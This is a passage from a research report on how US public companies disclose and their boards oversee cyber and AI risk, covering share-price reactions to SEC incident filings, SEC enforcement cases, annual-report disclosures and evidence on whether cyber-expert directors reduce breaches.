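A handful of companies also have a large effect on the averages. In Ostertág and Stanek's data, share prices fell by an average of 21% in the five days after four filings by industrial companies. Excluding those four roughly halves the average shortfall against industry funds, to about 1.5 percentage points. The later figures include Meta Materials, whose shares lost nearly 62% on the eighth day after its filing, for reasons not directly linked to the incident, and which went bankrupt soon afterwards.

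Ostertág and Stanek also tested whether investors reacted more strongly to worse incidents. They used a small language model to rate the severity of each reported incident as low, moderate or high. Shares rose by an average of 2.35% after the three reports rated high and fell by an average of 2.80% after the ten rated low. This proves little, because there were so few cases and the model may have rated them badly, but it is what one would expect if the reports gave investors too little information to judge severity.

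Older research has far more data but addresses slightly different questions. Ostertág and Stanek cite a 2016 review of 37 papers, most of which found that security incidents had a statistically significant effect on share prices. The review gave no average size for the effect, and most of the papers dated from before 2011. Ostertág and Stanek also cite a study by Cao, Phan and Silveri of 3,615 US companies between 1997 and 2019, which found that laws requiring companies to notify people of data breaches raised the risk of a later share price crash. A related paper connects this with managers who hoard bad news. If that is right, a disclosure rule can perversely lead managers to hold back whatever they can until it all comes out together.

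Evidence on whether one company's incident affects other companies' shares is mixed. *Disentangling the sources of cyber risk premia* (2024) looked at groups of companies with different levels of cyber risk around December 14, 2020, when the software company SolarWinds disclosed that hackers had compromised its product. After adjusting for general market movements, it found no statistically significant change in any group's share prices. An earlier study of the same event found a significant fall among the riskiest companies.

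Judging from this evidence, a material cyber incident probably costs shareholders a few percent of their shares' value on average over the following weeks, with the losses concentrated in small companies. The share price therefore gives directors of a very large company only a weak incentive to oversee cyber risk well. It is also a poor measure of their oversight, because investors react to the expected losses and usually don't know what the board did before the incident.

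### What the SEC has enforced

The SEC's best-known cyber case followed the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid malicious code in an update to the company's network-management software and used it to get into customers' systems. On October 30, 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown, alleging that the company's public descriptions of its security were misleading because people inside the company knew of serious weaknesses.

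The SEC also used a new legal theory to argue that poor cybersecurity violated the requirement that companies keep internal accounting controls. Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected the argument on July 18, 2024, because accounting controls exist to keep financial information accurate. He also dismissed most of the rest of the case, leaving only claims about a security statement on the company's website. According to Vaquill, the SEC dropped those claims on November 20, 2025, and cannot bring them again.

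The ruling limits what the SEC can do about bad security. If the court had accepted the theory, the SEC could have used it to judge whether a company's defences were good enough. The SEC can still act against a company that misleads investors about an incident or lacks a proper process for getting information to the people who decide what to disclose.

On October 22, 2024, the SEC settled with Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast, all victims of the attack on SolarWinds' software. It charged them with playing down the intrusions in their public statements. Each had described something it knew had happened as hypothetical or limited. The companies paid between $990,000 and $4 million each, about $7 million in total. Commissioners Mark Uyeda and Hester Peirce dissented, calling the agency's approach too aggressive.

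In December 2024 the bank Flagstar settled a case that involved both kinds of failure. After an attack in January 2021 it reported under Item 8.01 that it had "no evidence of unauthorized access to customer information". According to the SEC, the bank had learned the day before that the attackers had taken customers' names, addresses and social security numbers. It corrected the report two weeks later. Flagstar paid $3.5 million without admitting or denying the findings.

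All these cases concern statements companies made before Item 1.05 existed. The SEC seems to have brought no action under the new rule by early December 2026. Debevoise knew of none by February 2025, and ComplianceHub knew of none by May 2026. The SEC's recent record makes it doubtful that one was probable in 2026 or 2027, as ComplianceHub thought. The SEC (2026) reported 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September, and *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026) reports that those against public companies fell by 71%.

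The absence of cases could mean that companies are complying, and the short filing times offer some support for this. But the most likely violation is delaying the decision that an incident is material, which outsiders can hardly detect. The SEC could detect it by demanding internal records. For now, a company's main legal risk is probably still making a false disclosure rather than a late one.

### What the filings reveal about the board

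Item 1.05 doesn't require companies to disclose when directors learned of an incident, what they had heard about the weakness beforehand, or whether they took part in deciding that the incident was material. Two companies could file identical reports after similar attacks even if one board had spent a year pressing management to fix the weakness and the other had never discussed it.

The filing times give a little indirect evidence. If a company files five days after detecting an intruder, somebody in the security team must have told the lawyers and executives quickly, which is part of what a board should want from its reporting systems. But the executives may not have told the board. Vaquill advises companies to have their top lawyer convene the group that decides on disclosure, and lists the audit committee chair as one of about eight people who must be involved. In a company that follows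 that advice, one director might know about the incident from the start while the rest hear about it later.

The SEC's findings about Flagstar reveal more about what happens inside a company than any Item 1.05 report could. The people responsible for disclosure received regular updates about the attack, but the bank's procedures did not specify which factors to consider in judging materiality, which of them had to decide, or how to record the decision and pass it on to management. A director with no technical knowledge could have found these gaps before the attack by asking who would decide and how.

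Those facts emerged only through an investigation, and they were about managers rather than the board. The SEC brought the cyber cases described here against companies and one CISO, but not against directors. Shareholders have sued directors of SolarWinds and UnitedHealth, and what the board knew becomes a central question in suits like those.

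## What do annual reports show about how boards oversee cyber and AI risk?

Nearly every company that files a Form 10-K now has to describe each year how its board oversees cyber risk, while incident reports cover only the few companies that have had a serious incident. Law firms, accounting firms and advisers to shareholders have done most of the research on these annual descriptions. They have mainly studied the largest companies, and mostly count how many mention a particular practice.

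### Who oversees cyber risk, and who briefs them

At most large companies, the audit committee oversees cyber risk. The accounting firm EY reviews the filings of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue. Its 2025 review, *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (Niemann, 2025), found that 78% gave the job to the audit committee. The review covered 80 companies, and 96% of them named a committee of some kind, according to *Cybersecurity Oversight Disclosures* from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD). The law firm Clifford Chance got a similar result from 44 of the earliest filings under Item 106. *Form 10-K Cyber Disclosure Benchmarking (Largest Companies)* (Morrison, 2024) reports that 42 of those companies used a committee and two kept oversight with the full board. The audit committee had the main responsibility at 36 of the 42.

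Many more companies also now disclose who briefs their directors. In 2024, 70% of the Fortune 100 reported that the CISO did, compared with 9% in 2018. The Society for Corporate Governance's *Cybersecurity Disclosure Practices Trends* (2024) uses a broader measure, the share of companies that identified any manager who informs the board about cybersecurity. That share rose from 18% in 2018 to 42% in 2022 and 84% in 2024. It rose much faster after 2022, so Item 106 probably caused much of the later increase. The figures don't show how many CISOs started briefing their boards and how many were already doing so without the company disclosing it.

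Companies are vaguer about how often the briefings happen. In the same 2024 figures, 95% of companies mentioned frequency, but PwC's *Unpacking the first wave of Form 10-K cyber disclosures* found that only 33% of filers gave a specific interval, such as quarterly. The samples may differ, but words like "periodically" probably explain much of the gap. Clifford Chance found that the frequency varied widely between companies, so specific intervals would help investors tell them apart.

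PwC also found that only 8% of filers mentioned briefings or training to improve directors' knowledge. Item 106 doesn't require companies to disclose this, so the share that provide such training or briefings could be much higher.

### Why the descriptions look alike

Gibson Dunn's *Cybersecurity Disclosure Overview* (2024) comes closest to measuring how similar the texts are. It examines how the S&P 100, a group of very large US companies, answered one question in Item 106: whether cyber risks have materially affected the company or are reasonably likely to. Of these companies, 40% mostly repeated the rule's own wording, sometimes with qualifications. Another 38% changed the wording about future risks. The remaining 22% did not answer in that part of the form, though most of them pointed readers to their list of risk factors.

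This question probably makes companies look more alike than they are, because a company with nothing to report has few ways to say so. Companies have more choice in how they describe the board.

Suppose a hospital chain writes that its audit committee oversees cyber risk and receives regular updates from management. An investor learns only which committee is responsible, which they could have guessed. Suppose a second chain writes that its CISO briefs the audit committee every quarter and meets its members once a year without other managers present. It adds that the committee took part in an exercise last year that simulated two weeks without patient records. The investor now knows that directors can hear from the CISO without the chief executive in the room and have practised for a crisis.

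The second description also carries more legal risk. If the exercise never took place, the company has made a false statement. It is much harder to prove that updates were not "regular", so a careful lawyer has good reason to prefer the first description, even if the board does everything in the second.

One explanation for the similarity is that companies copy safe wording from each other, which hides real differences. The other is that large companies really do manage cyber risk in similar ways. Niemann found that 73% of the Fortune 100 sample now report following an external framework, such as the one published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, up from 57% a year earlier and 4% in 2019. If most companies organise their defences around the same few frameworks, accurate descriptions of those defences will sound alike.

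Banking groups want Item 106 repealed, partly because of this "notable convergence". In SIFMA's April 2026 letter, they say companies may be both copying their peers' disclosures and changing their internal processes to fit the rule, which might not be best for security. They have a point about frameworks and committees adopted for show. But if a company had no routine for briefing its directors and started one to avoid admitting that publicly, its oversight probably improved. The rule would then have done some good even if investors learned almost nothing from the disclosure.

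The filings can't show which explanation is closer to the truth. To find out, someone would have to compare the board minutes and internal procedures of companies with nearly identical descriptions. A bank whose procedures had the same gaps as Flagstar's could still truthfully file a standard description under Item 106.

### Does the wording predict attacks?

Some evidence, reviewed in *Cyber risk and the cross-section of stock returns* (Celeny and Maréchal, 2024), suggests that companies that talk more about cyber risk are more likely to be attacked. Jamilov, Rey and Tahoun counted cyber-related words in earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts, from companies around the world between 2002 and 2021, and the resulting score predicted cyberattacks. Jiang and colleagues estimated each company's probability of being attacked from the number of cyber words in the risk-factor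 section of its Form 10-K and other facts about the company. Florackis and colleagues measured how closely a company's description of its cyber risks resembled those of companies that had recently been hacked.

Celeny and Maréchal criticise these methods. Word counts gave many companies a score of zero, including 71% of those in the Florackis study for 2007. Comparing companies with past victims may give high scores to those that have already been attacked. A hospital chain hacked in March, for example, will probably write more about hacking in its next annual report.

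Celeny and Maréchal's own method avoids both problems. They used software to score 60,470 Form 10-K filings from 2007 to 2022 by how similar their paragraphs are to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. A portfolio that bought shares in high-scoring companies and bet against low-scoring ones would have earned an average of 6.93% a year. We would expect this if the score reflects a real danger and investors want extra return for bearing it. But they did not test whether high-scoring companies suffered more attacks. The return was also much higher, at 11.88% a year, before the first paper on the subject appeared in November 2020, so the pattern may be fading.

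These studies measure how exposed a company is, not how well its board oversees the risk. Companies that discuss cybersecurity at greater length seem to face more danger, so investors may be mistaken to treat a long discussion as a sign of good oversight. The studies also use data from before Item 106, and none of them separately examines what companies write about their boards.

It would be hard even now to test directly whether a board practice reduces cyber incidents, because by Block's count only 36 companies had reported a material incident by November 2025. Suppose half of all companies disclose that their directors take part in cyber exercises. If the exercises make no difference, about 18 of the 36 companies would come from each half. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the split would have to be at least as uneven as 11 to 25, with companies that disclose exercises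 reporting fewer than half as many incidents as the others. The test would probably miss a practice that prevented a quarter of incidents, even though such a practice would be well worth having.

### What companies write about AI

The SEC has no equivalent of Item 106 for AI. Companies write about AI under general rules, such as the one requiring them to list their most significant risks.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of these disclosures. It searched more than 30,000 Form 10-K filings from over 7,000 companies, covering 2020 to 2024, for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". In a random sample of 385 matches checked by hand, all but two were about AI. The share of companies mentioning AI among their risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, with most of the increase after 2022.

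In annual reports for 2024, 26% of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business. That is about six in ten of the companies that mentioned AI risk. Some may have good reasons. For example, a retailer might not use AI but worry about fraudsters who do. Others may have added a sentence because their competitors had one. Companies wrote an average of only 2.7 sentences about AI risk, which left little room for detail.

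Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also read 444 sentences from 50 companies, including the ten largest listed US technology firms. Legal and competitive risks, such as uncertainty about future regulation, came up most often. Companies were paying increasing attention to dangers that also affect the public, such as cyberattacks and fraud, but many passages were generic or did not explain what the company was doing about the risk.

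The share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025, according to PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), a release on research by The Conference Board, a business research group. An earlier count by the same group gave 72% for 2025, perhaps because some companies had yet to file. That count used a broad definition of AI that included robotics and automation, according to CFO Brew's *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks on 10-Ks* (2025). Niemann used a stricter test and found that only 36% of the Fortune 100 sample gave AI its own risk factor.

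### How many boards oversee AI

Far fewer companies disclose that their boards oversee AI. The best recent counts come from ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise shareholders on how to vote. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) covers 3,048 US companies of all sizes. Glass Lewis looked at the S&P 100. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026) presents the results, and *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations* (Morrison, 2026) gives the exact figures. Glass Lewis also tracks company policies on AI, and *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends* (Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues, 2026) gives its figures for Europe and for the Russell 1000, roughly the thousand largest US public companies.

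| Who counted | Companies | What they disclosed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niemann | Fortune 100, 2025 | AI among the risks the board oversees | 48% (16% in 2024) |
| Niemann | Fortune 100, 2025 | A committee responsible for AI | About 40% (11% in 2024) |
| Glass Lewis, in Morrison | S&P 100, early 2026 | Board oversight of AI | 54% |
| ISS | 3,048 US companies, early 2026 | Board oversight of AI | 8% |
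| Castro and colleagues | Large European companies, 2026 | Board oversight of AI | About 70% |
| Castro and colleagues | Russell 1000, to June 2026 | An AI policy | About 21% (15% in 2025) |

The difference between 54% and 8% mostly reflects company size. If ISS and Glass Lewis used the same criteria, 54 of the 245 companies ISS found would be in the S&P 100, leaving 191 among the other 2,948, or about 6%. By comparison, nearly nine in ten Russell 1000 companies disclose board oversight of cybersecurity.

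Even in the S&P 100, only 28% of companies disclosed both board oversight of AI and a formal AI policy. In total, 45% disclosed a policy, so 17% did so without saying that the board oversees AI. Another 29% disclosed neither. Wenger suggests that this may reflect uneven practice at a time when regulators have given little guidance.

Figures on directors' AI skills differ widely. Niemann found that 44% of the Fortune 100 sample mentioned AI when describing directors' qualifications, up from 26% a year earlier. The Conference Board found that disclosed AI expertise among S&P 500 directors rose only from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025, while cybersecurity expertise rose from 15% to 27%. If the 2.7% is a share of individual directors, a board of eleven would have 0.3 AI experts on average, and at most about three boards in ten would have one. Some of the remaining gap exists because the Fortune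 100 are larger companies. Niemann's measure is also looser, including everything from developing AI software to holding a certificate in AI ethics. Most of the companies that added AI experience to directors' biographies did so for people already on the board. Some of those directors had probably learned something new, but for others the companies may just have described their old jobs differently.

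Boards don't seem to make recruiting specialists a priority. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) asked roughly 600 directors of US public companies what mattered in choosing a new board member. Only 27% rated specialised expertise, such as in AI or cybersecurity, as very important, while 81% gave that rating to fit with the board's culture. Yet the same directors identified AI as the biggest challenge to their boards' abilities.

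### Should the SEC require more?

At a meeting of the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee on December 4, 2025, Atkins declined to require specific disclosures about AI risk. According to SIFMA's letter, he reasoned that the SEC should not write detailed rules for a single topic when its general rules already require companies to disclose whatever is material.

The share of companies disclosing AI risk rose from 4% to 43% in four years without a dedicated rule, which gives this view some support. The SEC did push companies, though, by repeatedly warning them about exaggerating their use of AI, and its staff asked for risks specific to each company. The banking groups also complain that Item 106 takes staff away from security work, especially at smaller firms, and an AI rule could do the same.

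Many investors want more disclosure than they get. In a 2024 Glass Lewis survey, 65% of US investors thought companies should clearly disclose the board's role in overseeing AI, and nearly half wanted that role written into committee charters or similar documents. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite earlier research that found companies often under-reported climate and cyber risk until regulators stepped in. They note that researchers still disagree about whether the SEC's cyber guidance made disclosures better or only longer.

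The case for a specific AI disclosure rule seems strongest for board oversight. General rules have led many companies to name AI as a risk, but few to explain who on the board is responsible for it. Judging by the cyber figures, a specific requirement would probably change that within a year or two, though many of the descriptions would be hard to tell apart.

### Policies and practice

Surveys of people inside companies give a rough idea of how much the filings omit. EY (2026) surveyed senior AI executives and concluded that companies' controls were not keeping up with their use of AI. Of the 202 decision-makers surveyed, all at US public companies worth more than $1 billion, 98% reported having a formal AI policy (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*). Glass Lewis found such a policy at only about 21% of the Russell 1000. The samples and definitions differ, but the most likely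 explanation is that most companies with an AI policy don't publish it, so investors can't conclude much when a company doesn't disclose one.

Having a policy also doesn't mean that people follow it. In the same survey, 91% of companies were testing or using AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Of those companies, 47% admitted that they had bypassed their AI governance at some point to meet a deadline. Among all respondents, 26% said they could not detect unauthorised agents on their systems.

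Organisations seem even less prepared for AI incidents. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, surveyed more than 1,800 security professionals for a report published in September 2026. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 64% said their organisation had never run an exercise for an AI incident. Only 8% said theirs ran such exercises regularly, and 17% said theirs included AI in broader cyber exercises. When asked about a written plan for an AI incident, 48% said their organisation had none or that they did not know whether it had one.

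By contrast, Niemann found that 58% of the Fortune 100 sample disclosed cyber exercises, up from 3% in 2019. The comparison with ISACA's survey is rough because its respondents work all over the world and many are probably at smaller organisations. But a company could truthfully report that it tests its incident plans every year without ever having practised for a failure of its AI systems.

In a separate poll of more than 3,400 professionals, ISACA (2026) found that 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident. ISACA later reported that only 12% of those polled said their organisation had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. A director could ask how long a shutdown would take and when someone last tested it.

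In the EY survey, 92% of companies that put their AI projects through a formal assurance review found problems, and the reviews led them to change decisions about deployment. Neely would also ask when a review last changed such a decision. If none ever has, the company probably hasn't looked hard enough for problems, though it may have an excellent record.

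## Do boards with cyber experts oversee the risk better?

A director who doesn't know how an AI system works can still ask how quickly the company could shut it down, but may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. The same is true of cybersecurity. If a CISO promises to isolate an infected network within an hour, someone who has run a security team may know which machines people tend to forget, but most directors won't.

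Cyber expertise probably makes some difference to how well a board oversees the risk, and most of the evidence suggests that it helps. But the evidence has serious weaknesses, and researchers don't agree on who counts as an expert.

### Who counts as a cyber expert

The broadest study of directors' backgrounds is *State of Cyber Awareness in the Boardroom* (Vallone, Frimpong and colleagues, 2023), which covers every S&P 500 board. It was done for the investment firm NightDragon and the board-software company Diligent. Only seven companies, or 1.4%, had a current or former CISO on the board. Including directors who had been chief executive or chief information officer of a cybersecurity company raised the share to 12%. A further 31% of companies had a technology executive but no cyber expert. Another 52% had only a director with a looser connection, such as a cyber certificate or a seat on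 another technology company's board.

Other counts use different tests. Lowry, Vance and Vance (2026), in *Inexpert Supervision*, read the documents that 1,000 randomly chosen US companies sent shareholders before their annual votes. Diligent Institute and Bitsight's *Cybersecurity, Audit and the Board* (2024) covers 4,149 large and medium-sized companies in several countries. Niemann counted director biographies that mention cybersecurity.

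| Who counted | Companies | Test | Share of boards that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallone and colleagues | S&P 500, 2023 | Current or former CISO | 1.4% |
| Diligent Institute and Bitsight | 4,149 companies, 2024 | Cybersecurity expert | 5% |
| Vallone and colleagues | S&P 500, 2023 | CISO, or senior executive of a cybersecurity company | 12% |
| Lowry and colleagues | 1,000 from the Russell 3000, 2019 | Disclosed cyber or related skills | 14.7% |
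| Vallone and colleagues | S&P 500, 2023 | Any of the above, or a technology executive | 43% |
| Niemann | Fortune 100, 2025 | Cybersecurity in at least one biography | 74% (46% in 2019) |
| Vallone and colleagues | S&P 500, 2023 | Any link to cybersecurity or technology | 95% |

The Conference Board's 27% figure for cyber expertise in the S&P 500 is a share of individual directors, which works out to an average of about three on a board of eleven. Most of those directors have probably never worked in security, since only 12% of S&P 500 boards had even one expert by the stricter test two years earlier. *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (Tonello, Marchis-Mouren and Jones, 2025) gives a lower figure, 17%, for the Russell 3000. It cautions that companies assess these skills themselves, and that the skills they list may reflect their priorities as much as their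 directors' abilities.

Formal training seems rare even among the directors directly responsible for cyber risk. Of 239 directors on the committees that oversee it at 62 companies, one had a formal education in cybersecurity and five had some training or a certificate (Harvard Business Review, 2026).

The share of CISOs who sit on a corporate board rose from 14% in 2022 to 30% in 2023, according to a survey cited in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *One CISO Can't Fill Your Board's Cybersecurity Gaps*. Only seven S&P 500 companies had a CISO on their board in 2023, so most of these seats must be at smaller or private companies.

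### Do companies with expert boards have fewer breaches?

Several studies have found that boards with cyber experts oversee the risk better. *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, a 2025 conference paper, uses incidents that US public companies disclosed between 2010 and 2021. It measures expertise as the proportion of directors with at least one degree related to information technology (IT). Companies with a higher proportion had fewer breaches, especially those that exploit human mistakes, such as falling for phishing or configuring systems wrongly. Their breaches also exposed fewer records and cost less. These companies did not spend more on IT, but the directors' expertise made more difference where the IT budget was large.

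Li, Krause and Withers (2026), in *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise*, studied whether chief executives of Fortune 500 companies had worked in IT and whether directors had ties to technology companies through other boards. From 2009 to 2018, both reduced the likelihood of a breach at larger companies relative to smaller ones, and they reinforced each other. Because this result compares larger companies with smaller ones, it doesn't show how much an average company would gain from the expertise. Haislip, Lim and Pinsker (2021), in *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, also found fewer breaches between 2005 and 2017 where the chief executive had IT expertise.

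However, a well-known paper by Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (2016), found that companies with a technology committee on the board were more likely to report a breach in a given year. Recently formed committees accounted for most of the difference, which shrank as committees became established. Investors still seemed to value the committees. When outsiders broke into a company, its shares fell less if it had one.

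Technology committees probably don't cause breaches. A made-up example shows how a committee or an expert could look harmful while doing some good.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies have a cyber expert on the board, and the experts prevent a fifth of the breaches their companies would otherwise suffer. Companies in more danger are more likely to want an expert, so suppose 15% of the 200 would have had a breach this year without one, compared with 10% of the other 800. With the experts, 24 of the 200 companies (12%) have a breach, compared with 80 of the 800 (10%).

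A breach enters the data only if someone notices and reports it. If companies with an expert find and report 75% of their breaches, and the others 60%, a researcher now sees 18 breaches among the 200 companies with experts (9%) and 48 among the other 800 (6%). The breach rate appears 50% higher at companies with experts, even though the experts prevented a fifth of the breaches those companies would otherwise have had.

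Suppose ten of the 48 companies respond to their breach by appointing an expert. A researcher who checks board membership at the end of the year will count those ten as companies with experts. The breach rates then become 13.3% (28 of 210) for companies with experts and 4.8% (38 of 790) for companies without.

Companies do appear to respond to breaches this way. *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* found that companies added directors with IT degrees after an attack. According to the American Accounting Association's *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance*, companies with past breaches were also more likely to write IT oversight into their audit committee's charter. The reporting problem seems real too. In *Identifying Data Breaches Timely*, Xu, Liu and Li (2023) found that companies with technology committees identified breaches faster, though the researchers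 had not yet ruled out other explanations.

Researchers can fix the timing problem by recording who was on the board before the breach. Differences in how much danger companies face are harder to deal with. Comparing each company with its own past helps, but it can make experts look more effective than they are. A company that appoints one after an unusually bad year would probably have had a better year next anyway, and it is also likely to have made other changes. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, found that companies strengthened their risk management and cut their chief executives' bonuses after attacks. So when *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* reports fewer breaches after companies added IT-educated directors, those directors may be responsible for only part of the drop.

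That paper tries to isolate the directors' effect from differences between states in the supply of IT-educated directors after the states adopted breach disclosure laws. The idea is that a company near many such people is more likely to appoint one, whatever its own risk. But the laws also change how many breaches companies disclose, which is what the paper measures. Unless the adjustments fully remove that effect, the test may not separate better security from changes in reporting.

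The paper's explanation of how the directors help is also open to question. It treats greater attention to cybersecurity in annual reports as a sign of a stronger security culture, but other researchers have used similar text to identify companies at higher risk of attack. Each interpretation may be right for some companies, but the text alone isn't enough to tell which one applies.

Diligent Institute and Bitsight measured security with Bitsight's ratings rather than reported breaches. The median rating was 730 at companies with a specialised risk committee and 720 at those with only an audit committee, which they called no significant difference in their Business Wire release. They also concluded that having an expert on the board is not enough unless that person is directly involved in overseeing cyber risk. That sounds plausible, but both firms sell products to companies worried about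 such risk, and a company that takes security seriously may both earn a good rating and put its expert on the committee that oversees cyber risk.

A board's attention to risk management may matter as much as its expertise, and a board can give that attention without having a former CISO as a member. The 2018 paper found that attacks were more likely at companies whose boards gave less attention to risk management. In the published version, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) found that when attackers took personal financial information, shareholders lost far more than the attack's direct costs. They argue that an attack should not damage a company's reputation if investors already understood its cyber risk. The loss beyond direct costs was smaller where the board had given more attention to risk management before the attack.

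Expert directors probably reduce breaches somewhat, but nobody can yet say confidently by how much. Most of the studies measure IT degrees, IT careers or committees, and few of the people they count as experts would meet the strictest tests in the table.

### What happens in the boardroom

Interviews can show what an expert does differently, though they can't measure breaches. Lowry and colleagues held 41 interviews with 38 people: 20 directors (five with cyber expertise), 11 executives responsible for security, and seven consultants who advise boards.

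Nearly everyone took cybersecurity seriously. Boards received reports from the CISO at least once a year, some every two months. Directors also took training and asked questions, but the questions were a weakness. Most of the experts interviewed said that directors without expertise tended to ask "How are we doing?" or, after an attack in the news, whether the same thing could happen to them. Some worked from lists of recommended questions published by professional groups. One consultant said that anyone can find a good first question, but that expertise matters for the follow-up questions, which depend on what the CISO has just said.

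Of the 13 directors without cyber expertise whose views were clear enough to classify, eight thought expertise made no substantial difference to questioning. All five expert directors thought it did, as did 12 of 13 executives and consultants.

CISOs often teach the people who are supposed to supervise them. They explain basic concepts, recommend what level of security the company should aim for, and suggest what their reports to the board should include. One gave the board a list of questions to ask the CISO. This may help the board, and a CISO who wants a bigger budget has good reason to want a well-informed board. But a board that gets its questions and its standard of success from the CISO has little basis for concluding that the CISO is doing badly.

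Some CISOs also leave out bad news. One said a former boss told them to always show performance in the best possible light, and admitted that work had gone less smoothly than the board heard. A later boss refused to show directors figures that made security spending look inefficient. Twelve of 16 executives and consultants considered such filtering a concern. Only a minority of the directors without expertise agreed, and most thought CISOs were unlikely or unable to mislead the board. Lowry and colleagues then surveyed another 33 CISOs, whose median guess was that 40% of CISOs filter their reports to make themselves or their superiors look better. Only 2% of those invited responded, so the exact figure is unreliable.

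Two cases show what difference expertise can make outside board meetings. At one company, a director who was also a working chief information officer asked for an independent security review. When other directors asked what the worry was, the director replied, in effect, that they couldn't know until someone had looked. The chief information security officer later credited this director with forcing the company to measure its security properly and commission the review. At another company, a director without cyber expertise volunteered to meet the security leaders every two months. The chief information officer described the meetings as three to four hours of training for the director.

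The first case is encouraging for boards without experts, because anyone can ask for an independent review. But several experts warned that directors without expertise may struggle to choose the right kind of review or judge how well the consultants did it.

The study recruited participants through personal referrals and included only five expert directors, who have an interest in believing that experts are valuable. The executives' agreement is stronger evidence, since an expert on the board makes their job harder. But the study records what people thought of each other's oversight, so it cannot show that expert boards prevented more harm.

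Its most worrying finding is that directors without expertise often don't realize they lack it. Survey results are consistent with this. In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), 73% of 160 respondents agreed that their own understanding of cybersecurity was strong enough for effective oversight, and only 27% thought their board would benefit from recruiting an expert. Some of them are surely right about their own boards. But in Georgia CEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026), which describes an industry survey, 95% of CISOs regularly updated their boards, while directors mainly listened.

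### Should one director be the expert?

An expert director can test what management reports, notice what is missing and tell the rest of the board whether the CISO is competent. Executives also prepare differently for an expert. One told Lowry and colleagues that a CISO has to be ready for harder questions when an expert is in the room. The board gets some benefit from that preparation even if the expert says nothing in the meeting.

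Some directors object that a former CISO may have little to contribute on strategy, pay or acquisitions, which take up much more of a board's time. This seems a better argument for choosing the expert carefully than for not having one. Boards can add a seat, and large companies can attract candidates who have also worked outside security, but the choice is harder for a small company with seven directors.

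A more serious risk is that the other directors stop thinking about cybersecurity. *One CISO Can't Fill Your Board's Cybersecurity Gaps* argues that a board is supposed to act as a collective, unlike a management team in which each person answers for one area. If ten directors wait for the eleventh to object, only one person is in effect overseeing cyber risk. That person may miss a meeting, be too friendly with the CISO, or be wrong. Some directors interviewed by Lowry and colleagues also worried that an expert would give the others a false sense of security.

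There is little direct evidence on how often this happens with cybersecurity. One director without expertise reported that everyone on the board kept asking questions after an expert joined. The director couldn't tell the expert's questions from anyone else's, which could mean either that the expert added little or that the director couldn't see what the expert added.

Expertise also goes out of date. Harvard Business Review quotes a director who is the technology specialist on several boards, lives in Silicon Valley and still has "a hard time keeping up" with cybersecurity and AI. The article concludes from its interviews that recruiting more cyber experts is the wrong use of a board's time and effort. That seems too strong, because directors who never knew the subject are presumably further behind.

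### The comparison with financial experts

Boards have more experience with financial experts than with cyber experts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a public company must disclose whether its audit committee has at least one financial expert and, if it doesn't, explain why. The law doesn't require the company to appoint one. The SEC used this kind of disclosure as a partial model for the cyber expertise proposal it later dropped.

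Companies have responded to the financial rule. All 1,000 companies in Lowry and colleagues' sample disclosed a financial expert on their board, while 14.7% disclosed a director with cyber skills. Demand for financial skill would have been high without the rule, but some companies would probably not have volunteered the information.

Financial experts on boards seem to be useful. Lowry and colleagues cite nine studies that link financial expertise to better financial reporting or related outcomes, and a 2005 study by DeFond, Hann and Hu in which investors reacted favourably when a company appointed a financial expert to its audit committee. Investors reacted this way only to appointees with accounting experience, not to those who qualified as financial experts in other ways, such as by having been a chief executive. Under a cyber rule that defined expertise loosely, most companies could similarly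 have named a former technology executive, and few might have gained anyone who could challenge a CISO.

Here too, it is hard to tell whether expertise improves oversight, because well-run companies may find it easier to recruit good accountants. But researchers can measure accounting failures better than cyber failures, because corrections to published accounts are public, while undetected breaches are missing from the data.

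Audit committee members normally defer to the experts among them. Lowry and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Couchoux in which members took on different roles according to how much they knew, and the less expert ones relied on the experts for the hardest questions. This can work because every member of an audit committee has to be able to read financial statements, so the others can follow an expert's argument even if they couldn't have made it. Outside auditors also check the accounts each year against detailed common standards. A board with one cyber expert usually lacks both protections, because its other members may be unable to follow the expert's argument and the law doesn't generally require an outside audit of a company's security.

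For that reason, a lone cyber expert could probably achieve less than financial experts have. This suggests that boards should appoint an expert and also train the other directors to a basic standard, although the experts Lowry and colleagues interviewed doubted that short courses could replace experience.

### What this means for appointing AI experts

Companies define AI experience as loosely as they define cyber experience. A general technology career is also a doubtful substitute for AI experience. One expert director told Lowry and colleagues that cybersecurity is its own discipline, with its own tools and way of thinking. Much the same is true of testing whether an AI system is safe to use.

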